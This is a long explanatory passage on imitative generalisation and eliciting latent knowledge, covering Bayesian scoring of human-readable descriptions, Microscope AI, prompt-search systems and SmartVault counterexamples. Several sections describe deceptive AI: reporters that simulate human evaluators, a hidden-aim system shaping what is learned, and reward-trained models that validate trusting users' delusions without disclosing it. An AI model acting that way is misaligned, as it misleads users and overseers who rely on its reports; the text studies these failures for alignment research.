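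The people who judge the rules have never heard of huskies, but they know that a breed's name usually refers to the dog rather than the ground under it. Suppose they give the dog rule a prior of 1 in 10,000 and the snow rule 1 in 10 million. The dog rule then scores higher by ln 1,000 = 6.91. People given the dog rule will recognise a husky on grass, and the final model learns to do so from their answers.

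We now add three photos of poodles on snow, all labelled "husky". People who use the snow rule give each of these labels a probability of 95%, while people who use the dog rule give each 5%.

| | Snow rule | Dog rule |
|---|---|---|
| Log prior | −16.12 | −9.21 |
| Log likelihood of the first 200 photos | −10.26 | −10.26 |
| **Score** | **−26.38** | **−19.47** |
| Log likelihood of the three poodles | −0.15 | −8.99 |
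| **New score** | **−26.53** | **−28.46** |

The snow rule now wins, even though its prior is 1,000 times lower. Each poodle multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.95/0.05 = 19. Two poodles would have given 19² = 361, which is too little to overcome the prior, but three give 19³ = 6,859. The scheme should behave this way, because whoever made the dataset may have used "husky" as a tag for winter pictures, and people who relied only on their expectations would never have found out.

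The same arithmetic also makes the scheme sensitive to repeated mistakes, because the sum counts the three labels as separate evidence even if one careless person mislabelled all three poodles for the same reason.

The prior also prevents z from listing the answers. A list of all 200 original labels would raise the log likelihood from about −10 to 0, but its log prior would be about −139, because people with no reason to favour any of the 2²⁰⁰ possible lists of "husky" and "not husky" would have to consider them equally likely. The list would also be useless for labelling new photos.

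Imitative generalisation is useful when people can't find the patterns in a dataset by themselves, because the dataset is too large or the patterns are too complicated. Barnes acknowledges that the dog-breed example doesn't require it, since labellers could study the photos and take notes.

### The correspondence with Bayesian updating

The objective follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after someone has seen the data:

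P(z | D) = P(z) · P(D | z) / P(D).

P(D) is the same for every z, so it doesn't affect which z is most probable. If the labels are independent given z, P(D | z) is a product with one factor for each case. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the result is the objective above. If each z is a single hypothesis, z* is therefore the one that a perfectly consistent person would consider most probable after studying all of D.

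Choosing only the most probable hypothesis throws something away. After the three poodles, the odds are 6,859 to 1,000 in favour of the snow rule, so a Bayesian would give it 87% and the dog rule 13%. Shown a wolf-like dog on grass, they would put the chance of the label "husky" at

0.87 × 0.05 + 0.13 × 0.95 ≈ 17%,

compared with 5% for someone who had only the snow rule. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk research, Barnes explained that the search is not meant to settle on a single hypothesis like this. It should find the best distribution over hypotheses. A description could, for instance, give a range for an uncertain quantity instead of one value.

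To cover this case, her post replaces the human prior with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Let q be the distribution over hypotheses h that z describes, and let p be what people believed before they saw the data. Then

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(h) · log [q(h) / p(h)].

The divergence is zero if q and p are the same and positive otherwise. The post adds the divergence to the log likelihood and maximises the total, but the divergence should be subtracted, because otherwise a description scores higher the further it departs from what people find plausible. Suppose the two husky rules are the only hypotheses, with prior odds of 1,000 to 1 for the dog rule. Being certain of the snow rule gives a divergence of 6.91, and being certain of the dog rule gives 0.001. Both rules fit the first 200 photos equally well, so the snow rule would win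 if the divergence were added.

With the sign corrected, the objective is

F(q) = E[log P(D | h)] − KL(q ‖ p),

where E is the average over the hypotheses, weighted by q. Writing out the divergence and applying Bayes' rule turns this into

F(q) = log P(D) − KL(q ‖ P(h | D)).

The first term doesn't depend on q, and the second can't raise the total above the first. F is therefore highest when q is the distribution that a Bayesian would have after seeing the data. Statisticians call F the evidence lower bound and use it to approximate distributions that they can't compute directly.

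The post concludes that the scheme would then give exactly the same result as a correct Bayesian update on all of D. This holds only under fairly demanding conditions. People's judgments must be consistent with a single prior and with the laws of probability, and the models must predict those judgments accurately. The labels must be independent given the hypothesis. The search must also find the best description, and at least one available description must express the correct distribution. If none does, even a perfect search finds only the closest one.

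Another condition is that people combine hypotheses as F does, by averaging the *logarithms* of the probabilities that the hypotheses give to the data. People who read a description of several hypotheses and judge how plausible an answer is would more naturally average the probabilities themselves, which can give quite a different result.

Suppose a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, with both equally likely at first, and 20 tosses give 15 heads. The odds that the coin favours heads are now 9¹⁰ to 1, or more than three billion to one, so the correct q is almost 100%. But suppose people read "there is a chance q that the coin favours heads" and judge each toss separately, in effect treating each one as if it used a newly chosen coin. They then give heads a probability of 0.1 + 0.8q on every toss. If their judgments replace the first term of F, the best value of q is only about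 79%, which gives heads a probability of about 73%, close to the observed 75%.

People can avoid this by scoring each hypothesis on the data separately and then averaging the logarithms. For a new case they should average the probabilities, as in the 17% above. The difference disappears if z describes only one hypothesis. The Bayesian correspondence therefore holds as an ideal, but people who simply answer the questions in the four steps would not quite achieve it.

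### How people come to decide the generalisation

In the SmartVault baseline, the network determines how to generalise from easy questions to hard ones. In imitative generalisation, people judge whether a rule that worked on snowy photos makes sense for photos in general, then apply it to the new, grassy ones. The final model learns from a random sample of the new photos and labels the rest, which avoids the baseline's distribution shift. Developers can therefore use held-out answers to measure its error on the new photos, and can check any later answer by giving the photo and z* to a person.

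The final model is a human simulator by design, but it simulates people who have z*. In the SmartVault, D could be records of past footage and actions, and z would help people predict what the cameras will show. Suppose the best z includes the fact that a certain flicker in the power supply comes before a false picture. People can use this fact to predict the footage better. They can also use it to judge whether the diamond is still there, as long as z describes the vault in terms of things like diamonds. As with amplification, a simulator of unaided people has a higher loss because of this help, but the final model still fails wherever the people it imitates get the answer wrong.

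Some readers of Christiano's proposal wondered whether the problem comes back at the last step, since the model that imitates people is itself a neural network with strange preferences. The reply was that these preferences matter much less when the network faces only cases like those it trained on. But a low average error doesn't rule out rare failures. One reader imagined a model that trains on N human answers and then answers 10N more questions, with a 1/(10N) chance of a catastrophic answer each time. It has about a 90% chance of giving no catastrophic answers in training, and about a 63% chance of giving at least one in use.

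Christiano agreed, and said that developers would still need something like adversarial training to find such failures. He argued that they would be worse off without this scheme, because they would have no way to tell whether a given answer was good, and the model might also be wrong on average. He also accepted that real cases will drift away from the training cases as the world changes. Developers could ask people to label more of the new cases, but some shift will always remain.

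Another reader raised an objection that applies to the whole approach. If an ordinary network's prior might lead to a system that hides its aims, that system could also affect what the network learns about the human prior, and could make the result look as safe as possible to anyone inspecting it. Nobody in the discussion answered this objection. A reliable way to detect such systems might also remove much of the danger from ordinary priors, and developers would then have less need for the scheme.

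The argument also assumes that models can learn to imitate people closely given enough examples. Barnes notes that if they can't, how they handle new cases will depend partly on people's abilities and partly on the models' own.

The search for z* is a weak point for the same reason. It looks for high-scoring descriptions, so it will tend to find ones that the model of the human prior rates as more plausible than people would. It could also find text that leads the model of the human likelihood to predict the right labels, even though no actual person would get them from reading it. People therefore have to keep judging new descriptions throughout the search. Their judgments correct the models' mistakes about people, but don't help with descriptions that mislead the people themselves.

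### Explanations that people have to use

A simpler plan would be to train one model to make predictions and explain them. Developers would reward it for correct predictions and penalise it for explanations that sounded suspicious. A reader of Barnes's post asked whether this differs from imitative generalisation in any important way.

It does, because nothing connects the explanation e with the prediction. The simpler plan rewards the sum of two separate quantities:

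(how accurate the predictions are) + (how plausible people find e).

A model can maximise each separately. It can use the snow rule for its predictions and explain them by saying that huskies are fluffy and look like wolves. Every prediction on the labelled photos is correct and every explanation sounds sensible, so the model gets full reward. It then fails to recognise a husky on grass, and nothing in its explanations indicated that it would. The experiments with planted mistakes found that language models can already write out reasoning that their answers don't depend on.

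In imitative generalisation, z appears in both terms of the objective because people have to make the predictions with it. A plausible description that doesn't help them predict the labels, such as "a husky is a breed of dog", leaves them guessing. If they give each label a probability of 50%, the log likelihood of the 200 photos is −139, compared with −10 for the dog rule, and misleading descriptions score even lower.

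No model in the scheme gets any reward for predicting the dataset directly. The search gets a high score only if *people* would predict well, and the models that imitate people learn to match their judgments, right or wrong. A reader asked Christiano what would stop the imitating model from learning facts about the dataset to improve its predictions. He replied that this would not reduce the model's loss, which depends only on what a person with z would say. Facts about the data have to go into z to affect the score.

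This still doesn't guarantee that people understand why z works. On AXRP, Barnes also describes a troublesome candidate for z that tells people to copy the output of a large neural network. People could follow it perfectly, and it would fit the labelled data very well. But they would be trusting the network on new cases, which imitative generalisation is meant to avoid.

The human prior for this description has to be low enough that it scores below the dog rule. Suppose the network assigns 99% probability to the correct label of each photo, and people using the dog rule assign 95%. On 200 photos, copying the network has a log likelihood of −2.01, which is 8.25 higher than the dog rule's. People would have to find copying the network about 3,800 times less plausible to offset this, and perhaps they would. With 20,000 such photos the gap grows to 825, and the required factor has more than 350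 digits. The prior stays the same as the dataset grows, so distrust of black boxes can't by itself offset the network's better fit on a large dataset.

The method needs a description, z, that shows people what the network has learned and fits the data nearly as well. It could be, for example, a long text or a network with labelled parts. Barnes hoped for a way of writing descriptions in which, whenever people could understand more of the network's structure, a z that revealed it would beat "trust this network". She thought this seemed possible but found it very confusing how to arrange it, and said in the same interview that no version anyone had in mind looked as if it would work.

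### Dividing the work with amplification and debate

So far z has been short enough for one person to read, but a description of everything a capable model has learned from a large dataset would probably be too long for that. People could use amplification to look up the parts of z they need. Or two models could debate what to predict about a case, assuming z is true, with each citing only the passages that help its side. Debate could also help people judge the prior, with one model pointing out an unreasonable passage and the other defending it.

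Help from the assistants can reintroduce the distribution shift. If developers trained the assistants only on the old cases in D and then had people use them on D′, people's answers would depend on how the assistants generalise. Christiano's solution was to train the assistants on both sets of cases, or to train separate assistants for each set.

Amplification might also improve the prior. A reader of Barnes's post objected that people are bad at judging how plausible even simple claims are, and that this is the main reason they need science. The reply was that science mostly collects more data, and scientists still need a prior to favour a simple theory over the endless others that fit. Nobody has a better source for that prior than people with as much help as they can get. If those people concluded that a neural network's preferences among theories were better than their own, they could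 adopt them. But their prior may still not be good enough, and if they adopted the network's preferences, they would be back to trusting the network.

Imitative generalisation can in turn help amplification and debate handle claims based on experience. In the AXRP interview, Barnes gave the example of two debaters who disagree about a physics problem. One has found over many problems that arguments from the conservation of energy tend to work better than arguments from forces. The other claims the opposite. Neither has a proof, so the only way to settle it is to go back through the problems. The first debater could claim that energy arguments did better in both halves of the set, and the judge could follow the dispute into smaller and smaller subsets, but doing this whenever somebody appeals to experience is impractical.

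With imitative generalisation, the developers extract these lessons once. A debater can then end an argument by citing what z contains about energy and forces. Barnes usually pictured debate running on top of imitative generalisation in this way. Similarly, H, the person in iterated amplification, could use z to look up the faint pattern in card fraud.

Suppose a dataset has a billion records and people have a million questions that depend on it. Reading every record for each question would take 10¹⁵ readings. Barnes spoke of a single pass over the data, though a realistic search would have to test many descriptions. Even if the search went through the records 1,000 times, it would take 10¹² readings, a thousandth as many. People would also spend some time looking things up in z, but they wouldn't need the dataset again.

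A reader commenting on Barnes's post asked whether having z improves safety at all. People using amplification or debate could in principle browse the dataset whenever they liked, so the reader thought z might make the system much more efficient without making it any more aligned. The reply was that efficiency and alignment are hard to separate. Suppose a model knows the answer to a question only because it has learned from a huge dataset. Without z, its developers lose capability if they search the whole dataset again, which is very slow, or if they refuse to rely on the answer. Otherwise they must hope that the answer is correct, which is a safety problem.

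The reader also asked whether the scheme would let amplification solve more problems or only solve the same ones faster, with a truly enormous speedup counting as solving more. The reply was that it would solve more. To match the scheme, a debate would need to be able to include a branch as large as the whole training dataset at any point.

The reader is right that z doesn't make the people or their assistants any more honest. If the assistants hide something, they can also hide what z contains. But the reply is still strong, because developers who have to keep up with rivals are unlikely to search a billion records for every question or to stop using answers that are usually right. Without something like z, many of them would probably just trust the model.

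## Forms the learned description can take, and whether people can judge it

In the husky example, the learned description was a single sentence. A description of everything a capable network could learn from a billion records would look very different, and nobody knows what form it should take. In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, Barnes treats this as a core difficulty and sets three requirements for the description, z. It must be able to represent whatever a neural network could learn from the data, an optimiser must be able to find a good one, and people must be able to use it.

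Meeting two of these demands at a time isn't hard. The weights of an ordinary network hold everything the network has learned, and gradient descent finds them efficiently, but a person can't do much with a billion numbers. A page of advice is easy to use, and searching over pages may be feasible, but a page leaves out most of the knowledge. A library might hold all of it in readable form, but nobody knows how to search for the right library.

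### A description written as text

Gradient descent calculates how the loss responds to a tiny change in each parameter. Words don't change by tiny amounts, so a search over text has to try whole edits and score each one. Christiano suggested having people write candidate descriptions, or small changes to the current one, and training a model to imitate them. The model would turn points in a compact numerical space into descriptions, so a search could move through that space in small steps. This would help only if the model is fairly easy to train and searching its space is no harder than searching over ordinary networks. Both conditions are guesses, though Christiano found them plausible.

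Even a perfect search might fail, because some knowledge is hard to put into words. Barnes points out that it is probably much easier to teach someone dog breeds with photos than with descriptions. People recognise dogs largely without noticing how, and labellers who had to look for features named in a text might do worse than a network. Diagrams could help, since people are very good at seeing. It is much less clear what would help someone follow instructions about how proteins fold.

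Barnes illustrates how long such a text might become by imagining a blind person labelling the photos. The text would have to explain how to go through each picture pixel by pixel and calculate where the edges are before it could mention ears or tails. The person could follow these instructions in principle, but they would be extremely long and very hard to carry out. Everyone faces roughly the same difficulty with protein folding.

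Christiano at first hoped that the length of z would not matter much. Nobody would need to write z out in full, because a model could produce any part of it on request and explain complicated parts in terms of simpler ones until people could read the result. About a year after the original proposal, he had moved away from this idea and expected that z would have to reflect the structure of the ordinary network instead, according to a comment quoted in *Notes on Learning the Prior* (Becker-Kahn, 2022).

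### A neural network with written labels

Barnes's other candidate for z is a neural network with written labels on its parts. For example, neuron 327 might be labelled as a dog-ear detector, and one output as indicating a husky. A person who accepts the labels can classify a new photo by running the network and reading the result. They can also check whether the units for pointy ears, a fluffy coat and a tail are active. If they all are, that supports the answer "husky" and helps with other questions about the picture.

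The search adjusts the weights and labels together to maximise the same objective as before. Developers could start from a network trained on the photos in the ordinary way, because it will already contain useful detectors. Barnes expects this to be easier than searching for a text that holds the same information. The labels can also be much shorter than such a text, because people can leave parts of the network unexplained. For example, the blind labeller can leave edge detection to the network and reason about ears and tails.

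The difficulty is making sure the labels are true. Suppose the network contains a circuit that detects snow, and the search labels it "husky". As with the snow rule, people who rely on this circuit predict the training photos perfectly, so the likelihood term does not favour a correct label over this one.

The human prior is supposed to guard against the mistake, because it covers whether the labels make sense given the network's structure. In Barnes's example, a person sees that a high value on the snow detector switches on the husky detector, with no contribution from ears, tail or coat. Nobody would recognise a breed that way, so the person can reject the description as implausible.

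This works if the snow detector is labelled correctly. But the search chooses all the labels, and it could get a higher prior by labelling the snow detector "fluffy white coat", which would make the connection to "husky" look sensible. To notice the problem, people would have to check the supposed coat detector's inputs and find that it responds to large white areas at the bottom of the picture and to nothing shaped like a dog. They can always do this in principle, because the lowest layer takes in pixels and the search can't change what a pixel is. In a large network, though, they would have to follow many connections through units whose labels may also be wrong. Running the network on pictures of empty snowfields would be quicker, but people would probably think of that only if they already suspected snow.

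So the prior gives some protection against false labels, but how much depends on how far down people can check them. Barnes acknowledges that nobody knows what kind of labels would let a person understand a computation well enough to judge how plausible it is, or access everything the network has learned.

### Microscope AI

The interpretability researcher Chris Olah proposed a related approach called Microscope AI. As Barnes paraphrases it, developers train a network and then use interpretability tools to examine what it has learned. They give this knowledge to people, who do the task themselves and never use the network directly.

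Barnes sees two safety advantages in this. Developers don't have to deploy anything that resembles an agent, and people can inspect everything before they use it. If a concept generalises badly, or part of the network is pursuing a goal of its own, people should find out before they rely on it. The OpenAI Microscope, a collection of visualisations of every significant neuron and layer in several image networks, is an early example of what the tools might produce. The team that built it learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart. Barnes thought it was too early to know whether such tools would let a person use everything a network knows.

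Microscope AI uses ordinary training, which is efficient but does not favour networks that people can read. Imitative generalisation involves a harder search because it looks directly for a description, z, that people can read. It also tests whether people have understood z by measuring how well they predict the data with it. Developers could use the same test in Microscope AI.

Both proposals need an object that people can understand and that contains everything the network has learned. Barnes notes that such an object may not exist for every network. Christiano and Geoffrey Irving both came to think that z would probably be more or less the network's weights. If so, Becker-Kahn suggests, imitative generalisation may reduce to a version of Microscope AI. This seems plausible, especially if developers start the search from a trained network, because most of the remaining work would then be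 to explain that network.

### Rating many claims at once

Becker-Kahn expects people to find it much harder to judge the prior of z than to label photos with it, because judging the prior requires them to rate all of z, however large it is. When labelling a photo, they need only the relevant parts of z, which assistants could look up.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected that he had no idea how people could judge the plausibility of a large z, even in theory. Such a z makes many claims about the world, and these may interact in arbitrarily complicated ways, so people can't work out the plausibility of the whole from its parts. Barnes replied that people would have AI assistance and would only need to judge whether a change to z makes it more or less plausible, but Barnes was unsure how much of an obstacle would remain.

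Comparisons make the task smaller, but the claims in z still interact. Suppose the search adds the plausible claim that a photographer took all the dog pictures in one studio, but z already contains a claim, hundreds of pages earlier, that the pictures show dogs in their home countries. A person comparing z with and without the new claim would have to know about the earlier one to notice the conflict. An assistant could search for such conflicts and would probably find this one, but others might appear only when many claims are considered together.

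The size of the effect is easy to underestimate. On the most direct interpretation, the prior of z is the probability that all its statements are true, so a single statement that is certainly false reduces it to zero. Take 1,000 statements, each with a probability of 99%. If they are independent, the log prior is

1,000 × ln 0.99 = −10.05.

If the statements all reword one claim, they are either all true or all false, and the log prior is ln 0.99 = −0.01. The two priors differ by a factor of about 23,000, even though each statement is equally plausible in both cases. In the husky example, a factor of 1,000 was enough to determine which rule won. People's ratings of individual statements are therefore not much use unless people also know how the statements depend on one another.

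*Learning the smooth prior* (Irving, Shah and Hubinger, 2022) discusses why this dependence is hard to handle. Irving assumes that z would be a network that generates statements on request, since no one seriously expects it to be a giant wall of text. Such a network can usually turn one statement into another by small steps. It might begin with "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf", replace "large" with "big", then change the resemblance to a wolf into a close relationship to wolves, and eventually arrive at "tomatoes are usually red".

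Suppose each of these statements has a probability of 0.9. Any group of the husky statements also has a joint probability of about 0.9, because they make nearly the same claim. Adding the tomato statement lowers the joint probability to about 0.9² = 0.81. A long series of other statements lies between the husky statements and the tomato statement, each closely related to its neighbours and almost unrelated to those far away.

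This rules out some obvious shortcuts. People can't assume that each statement depends on only a handful of others, because the network can keep generating rewordings. They also can't sort the statements into independent topics, because, as Becker-Kahn points out, for any two topics there will be a statement partly related to both.

An earlier experiment that Becker-Kahn cites produced series of sentences like this, and in one series the network generated "i can't do it" immediately before "i can do it". A z that asserted both would have a prior of zero. Irving also suggests attaching a probability to each statement, which could avoid the zero prior but would give people an even more complicated object to judge.

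### Whether small groups of claims are enough

People form opinions about complicated bodies of information, such as books. Irving thinks they do this by arguing from a few statements at a time, few enough to keep track of how they depend on each other. He hoped something similar might work for z. His *n-way assumption* is that the prior of z as a whole can be computed from the probabilities of groups of n statements.

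Shah thought that ordinary debate might be enough. In his example, one debater puts the prior of z at 10⁻³⁰, made up of 10⁻¹³ for the first half and 10⁻¹⁷ for the second half given the first. The other puts it at 10⁻²⁴, because they give the second half a probability of 10⁻¹¹. The debaters split the half they disagree about and continue until they disagree about one sentence, such as "a husky is a type of dog". A debater can then argue that this sentence has a probability of 99% and that nothing else in z makes a real difference to that probability.

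Irving replied that the judge in this debate considers only one or two statements, so the method seems to assume that pairs are enough. Shah answered that the last step could be a further debate, because the judge has to consider one sentence given all the others. The debaters could quote from z as they would from any large source. But neither knew what this further debate would look like or whether a person could check it. Irving took this as evidence that a suitable method might not exist, or would at least take work to find.

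Becker-Kahn uses a four-sided die to show that the n-way assumption can't be literally true. Consider three statements about one roll:

- The result is 1 or 2.
- The result is 1 or 3.
- The result is 1 or 4.

Each statement has a probability of 1/2, and each pair has a joint probability of 1/4. All three are true if the result is 1, so their joint probability is also 1/4. If the last statement is replaced with "the result is 2 or 3", the probabilities of the individual statements and the pairs stay the same, but all three can no longer be true together. A dishonest debater could quote correct figures for every pair and still argue for the wrong prior.

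Larger groups don't solve the problem. If nine fair coins are tossed, we can make ten statements about them, one for each coin that it landed heads and a tenth that the number of heads is odd. Every set of nine statements has a 1/512 probability of being true together, and so does the full set of ten. If the tenth statement is instead that the number of heads is even, every set of nine still has that probability, but all ten can't be true.

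Researchers might still be able to use the assumption if it is close enough to the truth. Shah considered blocking the misleading arguments, showing that a slightly wrong prior does little harm, or using larger groups as the debaters become more capable. Irving preferred a softened version of the first option, though he also allowed that the scheme might not work. He argued that a more intelligent debater doesn't necessarily find a larger flaw to exploit. For example, computers round numbers when they calculate, but some procedures come with a guarantee about the effect of rounding, and no debater, however intelligent, can find an input that violates it. If the n-way assumption had a similar guarantee, developers could add a safety margin.

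Nobody has such a guarantee. Becker-Kahn proposes working towards one by classifying the patterns of dependence that break the assumption. The die and coin examples are artificial, and similar patterns might be rare in a z that describes real data. But a z whose claims are consistent in small groups and conflict as a whole would get a higher score than it should, so an optimiser searching for high scores could find such patterns even if they are rare.

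A method that could judge z as a whole would also catch inconsistencies that ordinary debate misses. Irving takes an example from the economist Tyler Cowen, which assumes that economic stimulus makes sense only if supply responds strongly to prices, and that a higher minimum wage makes sense only if it doesn't. A model could recommend stimulus in one conversation and a higher minimum wage in another without contradicting itself in either. Hubinger suggests letting debaters point out how their opponent would have answered a different question. This would help with Cowen's example, but not with an inconsistency spread too widely to be summarised for a person.

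Interpretability tools would not avoid the problem either. In a comment on Becker-Kahn's notes, Irving argued that if some of what a model has learned is statistical, people will need a simplifying assumption to understand it. He saw two ways to make this safe. The simplified probabilities might be close enough to what the model has learned that the difference falls within a safety margin. Otherwise, the model would have to be restricted to knowledge that people can interpret, which would require something like a solution to ELK. The second way defeats much of the purpose of the scheme, which was supposed to help solve ELK.

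### Systems that search for useful text

Some recent systems carry out one part of imitative generalisation, the search for text that improves performance on a dataset. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe one that rewrites a language model's instructions, or *prompt*, and leaves its weights unchanged. It repeats these steps until it has used up its budget:

1. Choose an existing prompt and run the model with it on a few training tasks.
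2. Show a language model the attempts, their scores and any feedback, such as error messages, and have it propose a better prompt.
3. Try the new prompt on the same tasks. If the score improves, keep the prompt and test it on a larger set.

At the end, the system returns the prompt with the best average score on the larger set. In the first step, it chooses among the prompts that do best on at least one task, so that the search doesn't get stuck improving a single prompt. On four sets of tasks, this raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points when it always chose the best prompt overall.

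Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes a model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. They used Qwen3 8B, a small open model.

| | Original prompt | Reinforcement learning | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on six benchmarks | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |
| Questions that need facts from several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| Competition mathematics | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
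| Average number of attempts used | – | 24,000 | 3,936 |

GEPA did better on every benchmark except competition mathematics, with about a sixth of the attempts. This is good evidence that searching over text can be efficient without a gradient, at least for text of this length. The prompts also contain recognisable lessons. One is that if the first document gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region next. Prompts that GEPA developed with Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9 points, so the lessons were not specific to one model.

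GEPA keeps a prompt because the model scores better with it, and uses no human prior to judge whether the prompt's contents are plausible. A language model uses the prompt, so a higher score doesn't show that a person would do better with the same text. The model also has a great deal of knowledge in its weights already, so a short prompt may only help it apply what it knows, which is much easier than holding everything a network could learn from a dataset.

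Agrawal and colleagues also reversed the search to find instructions that made a model perform worse. The result mixed ordinary instructions with trivia, including that honey never spoils and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. It lowered GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on the competition problems from 76% to 10%, apparently because the model ended most replies with a placeholder instead of an answer. Few people would have predicted this from reading the text. If harmless-looking trivia can lower a score this much, other text might raise one for reasons that are just as hard to see, so real people need to keep checking the search for z.

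Biddulph and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, come closer to the purpose of imitative generalisation. They used GEPA to reveal in plain English what a flawed reward teaches a model. In one of their three settings, the reward favoured agreeing with users' delusions, but only for users who had trusted AI advice uncritically. The prompt that GEPA found spelled out the whole strategy, instructing the model to check how the user had treated earlier advice, then debunk the beliefs of sceptical users and validate those of trusting ones. Models trained by reinforcement learning very rarely mentioned in their written reasoning that they were treating the two groups differently.

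In all three settings, most of the prompts that caused frequent cheating of this kind also described it. Models that learned to cheat about as often through reinforcement learning mentioned it less consistently. When the researchers had a language model delete the instructions that described the cheating, the flawed reward generally went down and performance on what the developers wanted generally went up, so some of the remaining instructions were useful.

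These deletions partly serve the purpose of the human prior, since they remove learned content that people would reject. But they happen after the search, so they don't guide it. They also depend on whether an instruction is wanted, while the human prior concerns whether a claim is plausible. A language model made the deletions, although Biddulph and colleagues think a person could easily make them, because each search produces only one prompt.

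Deleting the obvious instructions sometimes left others that had a similar effect. A prompt that recommended words like "Quantum" and "Surveillance" tended to make the model support delusions with pseudoscience, even without an explicit instruction to agree with them. The snow detector labelled "fluffy white coat" poses a similar problem, because the label looks fine to a reader who doesn't know what the detector does. If a model already cheated before the search began, the prompt did not necessarily mention the cheating.

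The results also bear on whether text can express what a network learns. In two of the three settings, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning, and Biddulph and colleagues suggest that some strategies may be hard to put into words. They narrowed the gap by showing GEPA examples of how a model trained by reinforcement learning behaved. Like Microscope AI, this extracts readable knowledge from a trained network, but it uses the network's behaviour rather than its internals.

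A reader of the post by Biddulph and colleagues noticed big similarities to imitative generalisation and knew of no experiments on imitative generalisation itself. A more direct test would be to give people the text, score it by how well *they* then predicted the data, and count their doubts about its plausibility against it during the search.

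## Why both methods still need a translation from the model's concepts to ours

Suppose researchers had solved the problems described so far, so that the helpers in amplification were honest, nobody got lost in obfuscated arguments, and the search for z produced descriptions people could read and judge. Christiano and colleagues assumed roughly this in 2021 to see whether better labels would then be enough to train an honest reporter. They considered three sources of labels, each meant to catch a reporter that the previous one had missed, and concluded that some version of the human simulator could get past all three.

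| Who supplies the labels | Reporter that now gets some labels wrong | Reporter that can still match every label |
|---|---|---|
| The person who planned the vault's actions | One that simulates an ordinary viewer | One that infers all it can from the footage and actions, using existing human knowledge |
| People helped by amplification or debate | One that uses only existing human knowledge | One that uses whatever people and their assistants could learn within the budget |
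| People who adopt the best z | One that uses only what assisted people could learn | The same one, if the best z has no concept of a diamond |

### Labels from the person who planned the action

In the baseline, people label scenes after watching them. A trusted person could instead operate the vault by hand, try to fool the people watching, and then label the scene. The operator chose the actions to have a particular effect, so they know more than the viewers.

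Christiano and colleagues imagine 100 weaknesses in the camera's software that a person could find by looking. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. A viewer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, sees no sign that anyone has used them, and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. The operator labels the camera as tampered with. A reporter that simulates the viewer would contradict this label, while the direct translator would match it as long as the predictor has detected the tampering.

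A more thorough reporter could still match the label by checking for all 100 weaknesses before it answers. It needs no knowledge that people lack, since the viewer would have understood the trick if the operator had explained it. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the footage will look normal, it has presumably found the weakness, and a reporter that searches as hard will find it too. If the predictor has missed the weakness, the direct translator also gives the wrong answer. So the direct translator does no better than this reporter on any training question.

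The thorough reporter fails when the vault's AI system uses an attack based on a fact no person knows, such as the one about transistors in the earlier example. A human operator could trigger that attack only by luck and would be as surprised as the viewers, so the operator's labels would not reveal it.

### What people can learn within the budget

Amplification and debate are supposed to fill this gap by helping people discover new facts. But the operator can then plan attacks that nobody could have thought of before, and a reporter limited to the old knowledge mislabels them. In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, Barnes notes that developers can also train on questions nobody can answer yet if experiments would settle them, but doubts that such questions would cover everything a model has learned.

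The counterexample to this strategy is the argument about computation described earlier. Suppose training the predictor takes 100 units of computation, and the developers can use 10 more to get honest answers. The predictor learns the transistor fact during training, but people and their assistants would need 1,000 units to discover and understand it, so their labels can't reflect it. A reporter that simulates people with 10 units of help would then match every label and still miss the attack.

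There is little direct evidence for such a gap. Christiano and colleagues accept that the counterexample would fail if someone showed that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can. But they don't see how anyone would show this to a sceptic who answers "no" to every proposed way of discovering the fact. This makes the counterexample hard to refute, but it also means the counterexample doesn't indicate how large the gap would be for a real system.

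A 2022 post, *Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA*, objected that cost is the only problem the ELK report raises for these methods. The writer had expected a more fundamental objection to their robustness, and used an invented conversation at a yacht party to mock the idea that cost would matter in the SmartVault. The writer guessed that the report considers cost because it matters in the real world.

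The objection holds in the story, since the owner of a single diamond could probably wait for a slower and safer system. Companies in a race have less freedom to wait, which is why the 2021 report requires competitiveness. But the argument doesn't show that amplification would give dishonest answers if the budget were unlimited. It also doesn't show that amplification's other problems, which the report assumed away, are solved. Christiano had spent some time on those problems and thought the most severe difficulties were the ones that remain even if amplification works well.

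### A description with no diamond in it

If gradient descent is good at learning about the world, people could use it to learn instead of trying to match it on their own. Imitative generalisation would take the computation that the predictor would have needed and use it to search for the best z. People who adopted this z would know about the transistors, and could plan and label attacks that exploit them.

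For this to work, z has to fit with what people already believe. Ideally, it would add facts about transistors and leave concepts such as "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. But the search selects z for how well it helps people predict the data, and the best z might do this with entirely unfamiliar variables. People could then predict what the camera will show without being able to tell whether the diamond is still in the room.

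The Game of Life version of the vault can illustrate this. People there see only the number of live cells in each large block. One object they believe in has five cells and moves diagonally. They infer it when one block's total falls by five and another's rises by five. Suppose z consists of the three rules of the game, a probability for each starting arrangement of cells, and an instruction to add up the live cells in each block. With enough computing power, people could use z to predict the totals as well as the predictor does. But z contains no mention of the moving object. To say whether one is at a certain place, people would have to know which arrangement of cells counts as one.

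The search could also keep a familiar word but change what it refers to. If z used "diamond" to mean whatever makes the camera show a diamond, people would predict the footage correctly but label a perfect fake as the diamond. Christiano and colleagues consider an unnoticed change of meaning worse than a missing concept. The resulting errors would follow a pattern that a model could learn, and Friedl and colleagues proved that under those conditions every robustly capable system simulates its evaluator.

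A *concept mismatch*, or ontology mismatch, occurs when the model's internal categories do not match human ones. When ARC announced the 2021 report, it described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI system's model of the world and a human's.

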